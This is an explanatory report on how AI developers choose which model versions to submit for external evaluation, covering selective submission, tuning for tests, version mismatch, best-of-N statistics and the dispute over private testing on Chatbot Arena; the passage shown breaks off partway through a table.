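# How developers choose which model versions to submit for external evaluation

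## Who decides which version is tested

An external evaluation is a test of an AI system carried out by someone other than its developer. Governments, researchers and customers want such tests because developers have an interest in how their own products look. The evaluator sets the questions and calculates the score, but in many cases the developer chooses which version is tested, usually from several, and hands it over or provides access to it.

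The score applies to the version tested. How much a customer or regulator can learn from it about the product in use depends on why the developer picked that version, what it did to the version before the test and what it changed afterwards.

### What a version is

A version is one fixed combination of model weights, settings and surrounding software. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, as training proceeds. They also make variants, which are different versions built from the same base model. One variant that matters for safety work is the "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The release candidate is the version that a developer intends to ship unless a late problem turns up.

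One product name can cover several models. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in ability and cost. A programmer who requests "gpt-5.6" gets Sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

Settings also affect test results. Many current models can put more or less computing effort into reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's technical documentation lists seven levels, from "none" to "max". The highest level does not always give the best result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a correction stating that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at high effort, not maximum effort. Another setting is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that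 Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, improved its handling of such requests.

Safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers add to prevent harmful use, can change a score most of all. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra filters for topics such as hacking and biology. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that, as a result, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of cyberattack skill, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's main programming interface blocks the request by default. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026)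 explains that the newest pair is divided in the same way.

Developers also keep changing products after release. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 is dated June 9, 2026, and by June 11 the company had changed how one group of safeguards behaved. OpenAI's release notes record a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept the same name.

Face recognition software is simpler in this respect. Customers almost always run it as shipped, and its model stays fixed until the next upgrade, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). Successive versions from one company can still rank far apart. In January 2026, an algorithm from the security company Entrust ranked 178th in one category of a US government test, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

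### Where developers supply the version

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs that government test. It was long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but NIST has since split it into one programme for recognising people and another for analysing face images (*Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016). For a test on video, for example, developers, or vendors, sign an agreement, fit their software to an interface that NIST publishes, run it through a validation package and send it in encrypted form (*FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*). NIST then runs the software on its own computers and publishes the results under the vendor's name. NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes from the laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers, and they need not be on sale (*Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor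 Test*). Vendors have a strong reason to do well, since Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes", and sometimes an explicit requirement, for many public and private contracts.

The most prominent public tests of language models are leaderboards. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by asking visitors to vote between their answers. Developers may also enter unreleased models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until it has enough votes (at least 1,000) or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model. A developer may test several variants this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counts 27 that Meta tested before one release.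 Arena says in *Our response* that any developer may enter as many variants as it has capacity to handle.

Some developers invite outside experts, such as the research group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, to test a model before release, while there is still time to act on the findings. The testers look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or a tendency to deceive. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms. By default, testers get models that OpenAI intends for the public or considers ready for production. They get further access, such as to a helpful-only model, when the evaluation requires it. OpenAI has also supplied early checkpoints. It reviews and approves what the testers publish.

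Access of this kind can stop. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share their new models before release. The administration had dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American government's own framework for testing the most advanced models is voluntary, and the White House had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

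An evaluator can pick the version itself by buying access like any other customer, or by downloading the weights where a developer has made them public. The developer then cannot hold back a poor result. Arena takes a similar approach to released models, and nobody can pause or stop the process once it starts testing one. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits can leave too few runs for a reliable result. The developer can also change the model it serves under a given name, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. Even with a released model, the developer may still have some choice. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let the developer choose a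 system prompt for the test, a provision missing from the later rules.

### Three faults

When a developer chooses which version is tested, the result can be misleading because of selective submission, tuning for the test or version mismatch. Selective submission means entering only the versions whose results suit the developer, or letting the evaluator publish only those versions. Tuning for the test means changing a version in a way that raises its score on a particular test more than its usefulness elsewhere. Version mismatch means that the evaluator tested a different version from the one people use.

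These often occur together but can occur separately. An invented developer, Larch, has five equally good variants of a chatbot, A to E. Each would average 70 points over many runs of a certain test, but its score on a single run could be a few points higher or lower by chance.

Suppose that Larch enters all five privately and gets scores of 67, 71, 69, 74 and 69. It allows the evaluator to publish only the 74, which went to D, and then releases D unchanged. This is selective submission alone, because Larch did not tailor D to the test and customers get the version that was scored. The score is still four points too high, and D would probably score closer to 70 on a second run.

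Now suppose Larch chooses B before any testing because B is the cheapest to run. It submits only B and will accept any result, but first it trains B on exercises very similar to the test's questions. B's average rises to 76, yet customers find it no more useful than before. Repeating the same test would not reveal this tuning, since B really does score about 76 on it, but a new test of the same skill might.

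Finally, suppose Larch submits B as it is, with no special training, and publishes its score of 71. When the product goes on sale, Larch lowers the effort setting to save money, and B would then average 64. This mismatch arises without any selection or tuning, and it comes to light only if someone tests the product that customers have. OpenAI's o3 is a real case in which the benchmarked model and the released one differed. The released version can also be better than its score suggests, as it would be if Larch had spent the weeks after the test fixing faults.

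### The flattering version depends on the test

A high score on a leaderboard is good publicity, but developers may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, because a high one can mean delay, costly safeguards or attention from regulators. Charnock and colleagues mention both temptations. They argue that lasting access to the same model would stop developers from cherry-picking their high-scoring runs. They also warn of developers who report only results with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them.

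Larch could therefore send a leaderboard its strongest variant at maximum effort and send a safety tester a weaker one with every filter switched on, and both scores would be accurate. Scores can differ widely even when the weights are identical, as they are for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company could quote Mythos 5's scores to advertise skill at cyberattack or Fable 5's to reassure people. Anthropic identifies which of the two it used for each evaluation, so readers can allow for the difference.

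Developers' incentive to seek low scores varies. They can sell a model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released, and it uses Mythos 5.1 in a product that scans customers' code for flaws. A developer also has its own reasons to learn about a danger before the public does.

Evaluators also need different versions for different purposes. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know about the product as sold. A test for dangerous abilities often has to establish the most harm a model could do, which may require a version that no ordinary customer will ever use. Anthropic judges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Testing Fable 5 with its filters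 on would give little evidence about that risk. A rule that evaluators may test only the product as shipped would therefore suit a leaderboard much better than a safety institute.

### Reasons to test unfinished versions

A model tested before release may still change, but developers have good reasons to test early. One is that an evaluator who first gets access to a model on release day cannot detect a dangerous ability until the public already has it.

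Early testing also leaves time for repairs. Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and it planned to address the cause when training later models. Users of the site therefore got a different version from the one that showed the fault, a mismatch that seems unobjectionable. But early findings can go out of date. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a test period of 20 business days that the result no longer fits what the developer releases.

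A third reason is to learn which variant to ship. LMArena tells its users that AI companies already try many variations privately before a release, and that the site opens this process to the public. When critics attacked the practice in 2025, LMArena's operators replied in a statement quoted by the news site The Decoder that if such testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Larch could reasonably ask thousands of people which of its five variants they like best and ship the winner. It would be less reasonable to advertise the winner with the same score used to choose it, because part of that score may be luck.

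## Publishing the best of several versions

Larch's five chatbots were equally good, so the winner's four-point lead over their average was all luck. Real variants usually differ in quality as well as luck, so picking the highest scorer tends to find a better model but also to overstate how much better it is. A short calculation separates the two effects.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

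Suppose a developer makes N variants from one base model. Each variant's true quality is the average score it would get if the test were repeated endlessly. True quality varies around the family average with a standard deviation of τ. A single run of the test adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, because the questions or voters differ from run to run. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²).

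On average, the highest of the N scores exceeds the family average by:

c_N × √(τ² + σ²)

Here c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly, from about 1.54 for 10 draws to 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

Some variants that score well are good and others had a lucky run. Across all variants with a given score, quality accounts on average for a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the distance above the family average, and noise accounts for the rest. Since the developer picks the winner by score alone, the same shares apply to the winner's lead:

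real gain = c_N × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = c_N × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

The part of the gain due to luck is the selection bias in the published score. "Real" here means only that a gain would reappear on another test of the same kind, so real gains can include those from tuning for the test.

Take 27 variants, the number that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before one release, and let τ and σ both be 10 points. Then c_N is about 2.00 and √(τ² + σ²) is about 14.1, so the winner scores about 28 points above the family average. Half of that lead, 14 points, is luck. The same assumptions give these figures for other numbers of variants:

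| Variants tested | c_N | Winner's lead (points) | Luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 26 | 13 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 32 | 16 |

The first few variants add the most to the lead, and five give about half the lead that 50 would. If a rival had an equally good family of variants but entered only one, chosen at random, its score would on average be 28 points below the best of 27, though its model would actually be only 14 points worse.

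Testing the winner again with new questions or new voters removes the upward bias from picking the highest score. The winner's expected score on the second test is 14 points above the family average, compared with 28 on the first. Those 14 points are a real gain, because the developer did find a better variant. The second score is also noisy, but the noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. This holds only if the developer must accept the second result, since repeating the test and keeping the best score would bring the bias back.

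Using four times as many questions would also help, by halving σ to 5 points. The best of 27 variants would then lead by about 22 points, of which only 4 or 5 would be luck. The real gain would rise from 14 points to 18, because a more precise test identifies the best variant more reliably.

The formulas also apply when a developer wants a low score, as it might on a test for dangerous abilities. It could publish the lowest of 27 results, which under the same assumptions would be 28 points below the family average. Half of that difference would again be due to luck.

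*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much luck can raise the top variant's score on Chatbot Arena. It treats all 27 variants as equally good, so any lead comes from noise. In a sample of 4,676 votes, with a median of 163 per model, the best of 27 gained 45 points on the Elo rating scale. A lead of that size implies that voters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 56% of direct comparisons, and it is enough to make neighbouring models swap places. But models have a median of 3,464 votes when they enter the live leaderboard, and Messing projects a gain of only 10 points at that volume. The drop is roughly as expected, since this kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

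Noise does not always shrink this way. Some evaluators use an AI model as the judge instead of human voters, and a single judge with a single prompt has the same biases however many answers it grades. Messing projects a gain of 41 points for that design at the same volume. Averaging over three judges and five wordings of the prompt reduces the projected gain to 7 points.

### Siblings share their errors

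The calculation so far assumes that each variant's noise is independent of the others'. On a fixed benchmark, where every model answers the same questions, the noise is usually correlated. Variants of one base model tend to get the same questions wrong, so a set of questions that happens to suit one variant probably suits the others too.

Each variant's noise has a part that all the siblings share and a part of its own. If the correlation between two siblings' noise is ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the variant's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every score in the family by the same amount, so it cannot change which variant wins. The formulas for the winner's lead therefore still hold with σ² replaced by (1 − ρ)σ².

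In the example with 27 variants, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the luck from 14 points to about 8. At 0.9, the luck is about 2 points and the real gain is 19. If the variants are identical copies, testing 27 gives no advantage over testing one. The published score still includes the shared noise, since the questions may have been easy for the whole family, but picking a winner doesn't increase that error.

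How much a developer can inflate a score by testing many variants depends on how many there are and how much they differ, and leaderboard readers seldom know either.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a particular competitor stopped being good evidence of a better model. This doesn't require an estimate of how many variants the developer actually tested. The approach resembles the "file drawer" calculation that Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979, which gives the number of unpublished null results needed to undermine a published finding.

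Their model has k hidden variants from one developer and one fixed competitor. After rescaling so that every score has a variance of 1, the scores are:

variant = quality + √ρ_b × Z + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) × F + √(1 − ρ_w) × ε

competitor = quality + √ρ_b × Z + √(1 − ρ_b) × ε′

Z is the difficulty of the questions, which affects every model. F is the luck that the siblings share, ε is each variant's own luck, and ε′ is the competitor's. All are independent normal draws. The correlation between two siblings is ρ_w (w for "within" the family), and the correlation between a sibling and the competitor is ρ_b (b for "between").

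The published margin is the best variant's score minus the competitor's. Z cancels out because hard questions lower both scores equally. Yang and Chen test the hypothesis that none of the k variants is truly better than the competitor. Under that hypothesis, a large margin is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so they calculate its probability in that case.

The calculation first holds fixed everything that the k margins have in common, namely the family's luck and the competitor's. Call the total G. The variants' remaining luck is independent, so the probability that all k margins stay below some value m is a single probability raised to the power k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that at least one margin exceeds m, and the last step is to average over the possible values of G:

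P(margin > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and G has variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. Yang and Chen count the lead as supported if the result for the published margin is 5% or less.

Whether the lead is supported depends on k, the number of hidden variants, and ρ_w, the correlation between sibling variants, neither of which is public. The paper therefore reports a sensitivity curve showing the largest k at which the lead is still supported for each assumed value of ρ_w. If the curve reads 17 at a correlation of 0.56, for example, the lead would hold up against as many as 17 hidden variants, provided every pair of siblings had a correlation of at least 0.56. At a correlation of 0.56, it would not hold up against 27. The curve does not show how many variants the developer actually tested.

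### When 27 tries count as five

With a single try, a lead must exceed 1.645 standard errors to pass the 5% test. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the margin.) With 27 independent tries it must reach about 2.90. Correlated tries fall somewhere in between. When ρ_b is 0.5, Yang and Chen find these thresholds for 27 variants:

| Lowest correlation between siblings | Lead needed (standard errors) | Equivalent independent tries |
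|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

So 27 correlated tries can be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. Part of the reduction occurs because every margin subtracts the same competitor's score, so an unlucky run by the competitor widens all 27 margins at once. Even if all the models' scores were uncorrelated, the margins would have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

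The formula has to use the lowest correlation between any two models in the family, rather than the average. If a developer had 26 near-copies and one very different model, the average correlation would be high even though the different model gave the developer a real second chance at a lucky score.

The correlation between variants also has to be calculated from the score that the leaderboard ranks by. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested them on two benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they took the equal-weight average of the two benchmark scores, which is how the leaderboard they studied combines its benchmarks.

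The gap arises because GSM8K is much shorter than MMLU. It supplies only 8.6% of the questions, but scores on a shorter test are noisier, so GSM8K accounts for about 91% of the variance in the average score when the two tests are weighted equally. The siblings' results were much less correlated on GSM8K (0.40) than on MMLU (0.94). Pooling the questions therefore gives a correlation that mostly reflects MMLU, while luck in the ranking comes mostly from GSM8K. For 27 variants, the threshold would be about 2.2 standard errors at a correlation of 0.90 and about 2.7 at 0.46, so a lead of 2.5 standard errors would pass only at the higher correlation.

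The figure of 0.46 comes from treating the individual questions as a random sample and the subjects as fixed. When Yang and Chen let the choice of MMLU subjects vary as well, the correlation of the average score rose to 0.92. Siblings are strong and weak in the same subjects, so a different mix of subjects would raise or lower their scores together. The lower figure applies to how the models would do on new questions in the same subjects, and the higher one to how they would do on a new set of subjects.

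The training method also matters. Across five sets of variants made by ordinary fine-tuning, the typical correlation of the average score ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. It was 0.81 in a sixth set, for which the researchers used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Preference optimisation had changed the base model much less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

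### The audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Their data covered 395 models and 28,659 questions. They examined 394 claims implied by the ranking. Each claim was that a model was better than the next model below it from a different developer.

For 391 of these claims, the lead was too small to pass even the ordinary test for a single try. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test requires. On this leaderboard, sampling noise undermined far more claims than hidden selection could. The finding concerns only neighbours, which are often nearly equal in quality, so the leaderboard may still separate strong models from weak ones.

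The three remaining claims were those of the top three models, and they fared differently when Yang and Chen allowed for hidden variants:

- The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors. If siblings had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would survive up to 17 tries, or only 8 after a further allowance for error in the estimated inputs. With that allowance, surviving 27 tries would take a correlation of at least 0.849. In the public families that Yang and Chen measured on the same six-benchmark score, the highest minimum was 0.792.
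- The second-placed model led by 3.26 standard errors, but its answers were so similar to its competitor's that the formula did not apply at 0.56. A cruder correction, which multiplies the error probability by the number of tries and needs no assumption about correlation, still supported the lead at 27 tries.
- The third-placed model led by 1.81 standard errors, and three tries would be enough to undermine the claim.

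A few leads are so large that the number of tries doesn't matter much. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every correction for 27 variants.

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena. Nobody has documented how many private variants developers tried before entering this leaderboard, but its public submission history shows that repeated entry was normal. The 1,663 organisations in that history made an average of six submissions each, and 3.2% made at least 27.

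On Chatbot Arena, correlation between variants' scores may do less to limit the inflation from publishing the best one. Different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so the variants do not all benefit from the same lucky set of questions. In public Arena data, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from the same developer. They looked at only five pairs and did not reproduce Arena's full scoring method, but if the result is right, luck raises the best score more with each extra variant on Arena than it would on a fixed benchmark.

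### What the method cannot establish

The most important unknown is the correlation within a private family of variants. Yang and Chen measured public models and models they trained themselves, but not the private checkpoints of leading AI companies. The Qwen experiments show that a correlation measured for one kind of training can be badly wrong for another, so using 0.56 or 0.86 in a given case is an assumption.

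The formula performed reasonably well in tests. Yang and Chen simulated selecting a winner 100,000 times in each of 12 public families, and the formula never understated the chance of a large lucky margin. In the families they trained themselves, it clearly failed in one of 18 comparisons, where the variants' scores and the competitor's had different amounts of noise. A version that allows for such differences corrected the failure.

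The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results from the benchmark. The guarantee would not hold if the developer used each result to design the next variant, no matter how many tries it declared.

A lead that fails the test may still be real, since failing means only that luck could plausibly explain it. Failing is also not evidence that the developer tested anything in private. Strictly, a lead that passes shows only that at least one variant in the family beats the competitor, and that variant may not be the published one. But if the statistical model's assumptions hold, the same threshold also limits to 5% the overall chance of endorsing a published model that is no better than its competitor.

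Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they had and request a record of how they finalized the set before getting feedback. They acknowledge that a declared number proves little without this record. An operator that could see every candidate's results could measure the correlation directly, and one with fresh test data could score the winner again on that data.

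### What readers can infer from silence

Economists have a well-known argument that none of this should be necessary, because developers with good results will publish them and readers will assume the worst about developers that don't. The standard sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

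Suppose buyers know that Larch has exactly one test score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80. Larch can withhold the score but cannot falsify it. If buyers assumed that an unpublished score was 70 on average, Larch would publish anything higher. Buyers who realised this would conclude that a withheld score was between 60 and 70, or 65 on average. Larch would then do better to publish anything above 65, and buyers would lower their estimate again. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until Larch has a reason to publish any score above 60.

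In Milgrom's version, a salesman has N pieces of information about a product. He may conceal any of them but may not lie, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. Milgrom proves that if the buyer responds rationally to every possible report, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

He also considers a buyer who has time for only k of the N pieces. The salesman can then report the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every piece left out is no better than the worst one reported. The selection does not fool the buyer, who knows how many pieces the salesman had to choose from.

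Both results depend on that knowledge. Milgrom points out that full disclosure requires the buyer to be able to check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that one could model concealment by making N random and unverifiable, but does not pursue the idea.

A leaderboard that allows private testing puts readers in that position. Suppose Larch publishes a score of 74 from a test with noise of 3 points, and that all its variants are equally good. If Larch tested only once, 74 is a fair estimate of its quality. If 74 was the best of 5 scores, a fair estimate is 70.5, and if it was the best of 27, about 68. Readers who do not know how many variants each developer tested might subtract 3.5 points from every score as a compromise. That would penalise a developer that had tested only once and could not prove it, while one that had tested 27 variants would still be rated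 2.5 points too high. The compromise gives every developer a reason to test more variants and does not require any of them to disclose the missing results.

Selected evidence can still be good evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random result with the best of k results for a reader who knows k. One of its examples is the French agrégation, a recruitment exam for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. The examiners know this and can mark accordingly.

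A reader who knows k can subtract the expected inflation, so selection helps that reader if it makes the winning score more predictable than a single score. Whether it does depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise, the best score among ten equally good variants varies only about 59% as much from one occasion to another as a single score does. For any given rate of wrongly accepting bad products, a buyer who sees the best score will therefore wrongly reject fewer good ones than a buyer who sees a single score. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that this advantage keeps growing as k rises, and that with normal noise an unlimited number of tries would reveal the true quality exactly.

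With exponential noise, very lucky results are more common, and the best of ten scores varies about a quarter more than a single score. The reader would then learn more from a random result than from the best one. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, which lies between the two cases, selecting the best result makes no difference to how much the reader learns.

Even a hidden k need not be a problem if readers can work it out. In another of their models, the sender privately chooses how many results to collect, but the evaluator knows what collecting them costs and can predict the choice. If the noise has thin tails, like the normal distribution, and results are cheap enough to collect, the evaluator does better with one hand-picked result than with any number of random ones, because the sender bears most of the cost of gathering the information. The evaluator may also do better by refusing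 to look at more than one result, since reading a full disclosure takes time and money.

These results apply only partly to leaderboards. Di Tillio and colleagues treat every result as a measurement of the same underlying quality, whereas variants of a model can differ in quality. A larger problem is that they assume readers know k or can predict it. They find that slight uncertainty about k does little harm where selection helps, but that greater uncertainty tends to harm the reader, and they leave the general case open. A reader who is unaware of the selection can end up accepting almost everything as k grows, and then does no better than someone with no evidence.

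Developers' budgets and the number of variants they test vary widely, so readers can seldom predict how many a given company tried. When a developer publishes one score and mentions no others, readers can't infer that it tried only one variant or that it is hiding bad results. They can reasonably give less weight to a narrow lead when private tests are cheap and unrecorded. If the evaluator published how many variants each developer entered, readers would know how many results were missing, and a developer's silence about them would again count against it.

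## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena. In 2025, a group of researchers counted the unreleased models that companies were testing there and argued that private testing had distorted the rankings. Arena replied that the distortion was very small. The two sides disagreed mostly because they defined distortion differently.

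### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena calls this a battle. Ranking models by the share of battles they won would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that voters prefer model i to model j with this probability:

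P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

Only the differences between scores matter. A model rated 10 points above another should win about 51% of their battles. A 50-point lead raises this to 57%, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

Chatbot Arena's ranking method can compare two models that were never paired in a battle, as long as other battles link them. But it assumes that each model's results are a fair sample of how it performs. A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the best result breaks that assumption.

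Arena has corrected for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the calculation for each bias.

Arena now also gives each model a "rank spread", the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. For the best rank, Arena counts as ahead only the rivals whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's. For the worst, it counts every rival whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's. The rank spread accounts for chance in the votes, but not for a developer's choice among variants.

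### Asking the models who they are

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses records of 2 million battles and leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had apparently removed private variants from the records before sharing them, so the researchers had to find the variants another way.

From January to March 2025, researchers ran a script that took part in about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. It asked both models "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked who had trained them. It then asked a question they were likely to agree on, such as whether the Earth is round, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the rankings.

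Many of the answers clearly identified the developer. A model labelled "kronus", for example, named Meta as its developer 73 times. The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers could not identify another 14 private models that the script encountered.

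Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS 2025 version doesn't name Meta, but it adds that the developer of the 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

A model's account of its own origin can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers reassigned them to Arena. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two answers each. Other companies also build on Meta's public Llama models, and two private models from Nvidia called themselves "Llama Nemotron". But the script could easily have missed variants that appeared in few battles. It found six from the AI company Cohere, while Arena counted nine over a slightly longer period. Arena published a list of what it considered errors in the paper, and the list doesn't include the figure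 of 27.

The researchers believe the practice was older than their data. They note that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. They think one company was unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Google could also have finished two successive versions a week apart.

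### The researchers' own stake

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere competes on the leaderboard with its own language models. A ninth author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the leaderboard.

The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted Cohere's models to Arena, and that this experience led to the study. They had noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse model appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals. They asked Arena's organisers about this in November 2024 and learned during the discussions that some companies were testing several variants privately.

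Cohere had a commercial interest in the findings, and Arena had an interest in defending its leaderboard. Readers can calculate the effect of luck from the number of votes, without relying on either side.

### Two figures for one simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the score of the best one. Their summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text and appendix give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

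These figures cannot both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. By the best-of-N formula, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27.

The larger of the two figures for the gain from 20 variants, 100 points rather than 50, is probably left over from an earlier draft. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises a simulation with a 100-point gain for drawing scores at random from a normal distribution without using the Bradley-Terry model. The paper's May 2025 revision instead describes simulating battles and calculating Bradley-Terry scores from them. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives neither figure. The 50-point gain is therefore the better one to quote, though it still depends on how much the researchers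 assumed the variants differed in quality.

### The live experiment

The researchers also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were the same. They also compared two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests.

| Models submitted | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
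|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

The figures in brackets are the two sides of each confidence interval. Arena complained that the paper originally left them out, and said that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise. That is correct. If these are 95% intervals, as is usual, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15, and two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

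But the researchers' point holds even if the gap isn't unusual. Four other models ranked between two copies of the same model by chance, and a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from such differences.

The 38-point gap between the different variants is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so there was probably some real difference between them. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained.

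### How much luck remains after 3,000 votes

Arena ran its own simulation of a developer submitting identical models many times. Starting from real Arena data, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

The noise in a rating gives a simple check on this. When two models are equally strong, each vote is like the toss of a fair coin, and the standard error of β after n votes is 2/√n. On Arena's scale, this becomes:

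noise ≈ 347 / √n points

After 3,000 votes, the noise is about 6.3 points. The formula treats the opponents' ratings as exact and every battle as even, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Multiplying the noise by the expected maximum of N normal draws gives the average gain from publishing the best of N identical variants:

| Votes per variant | Noise (points) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
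|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
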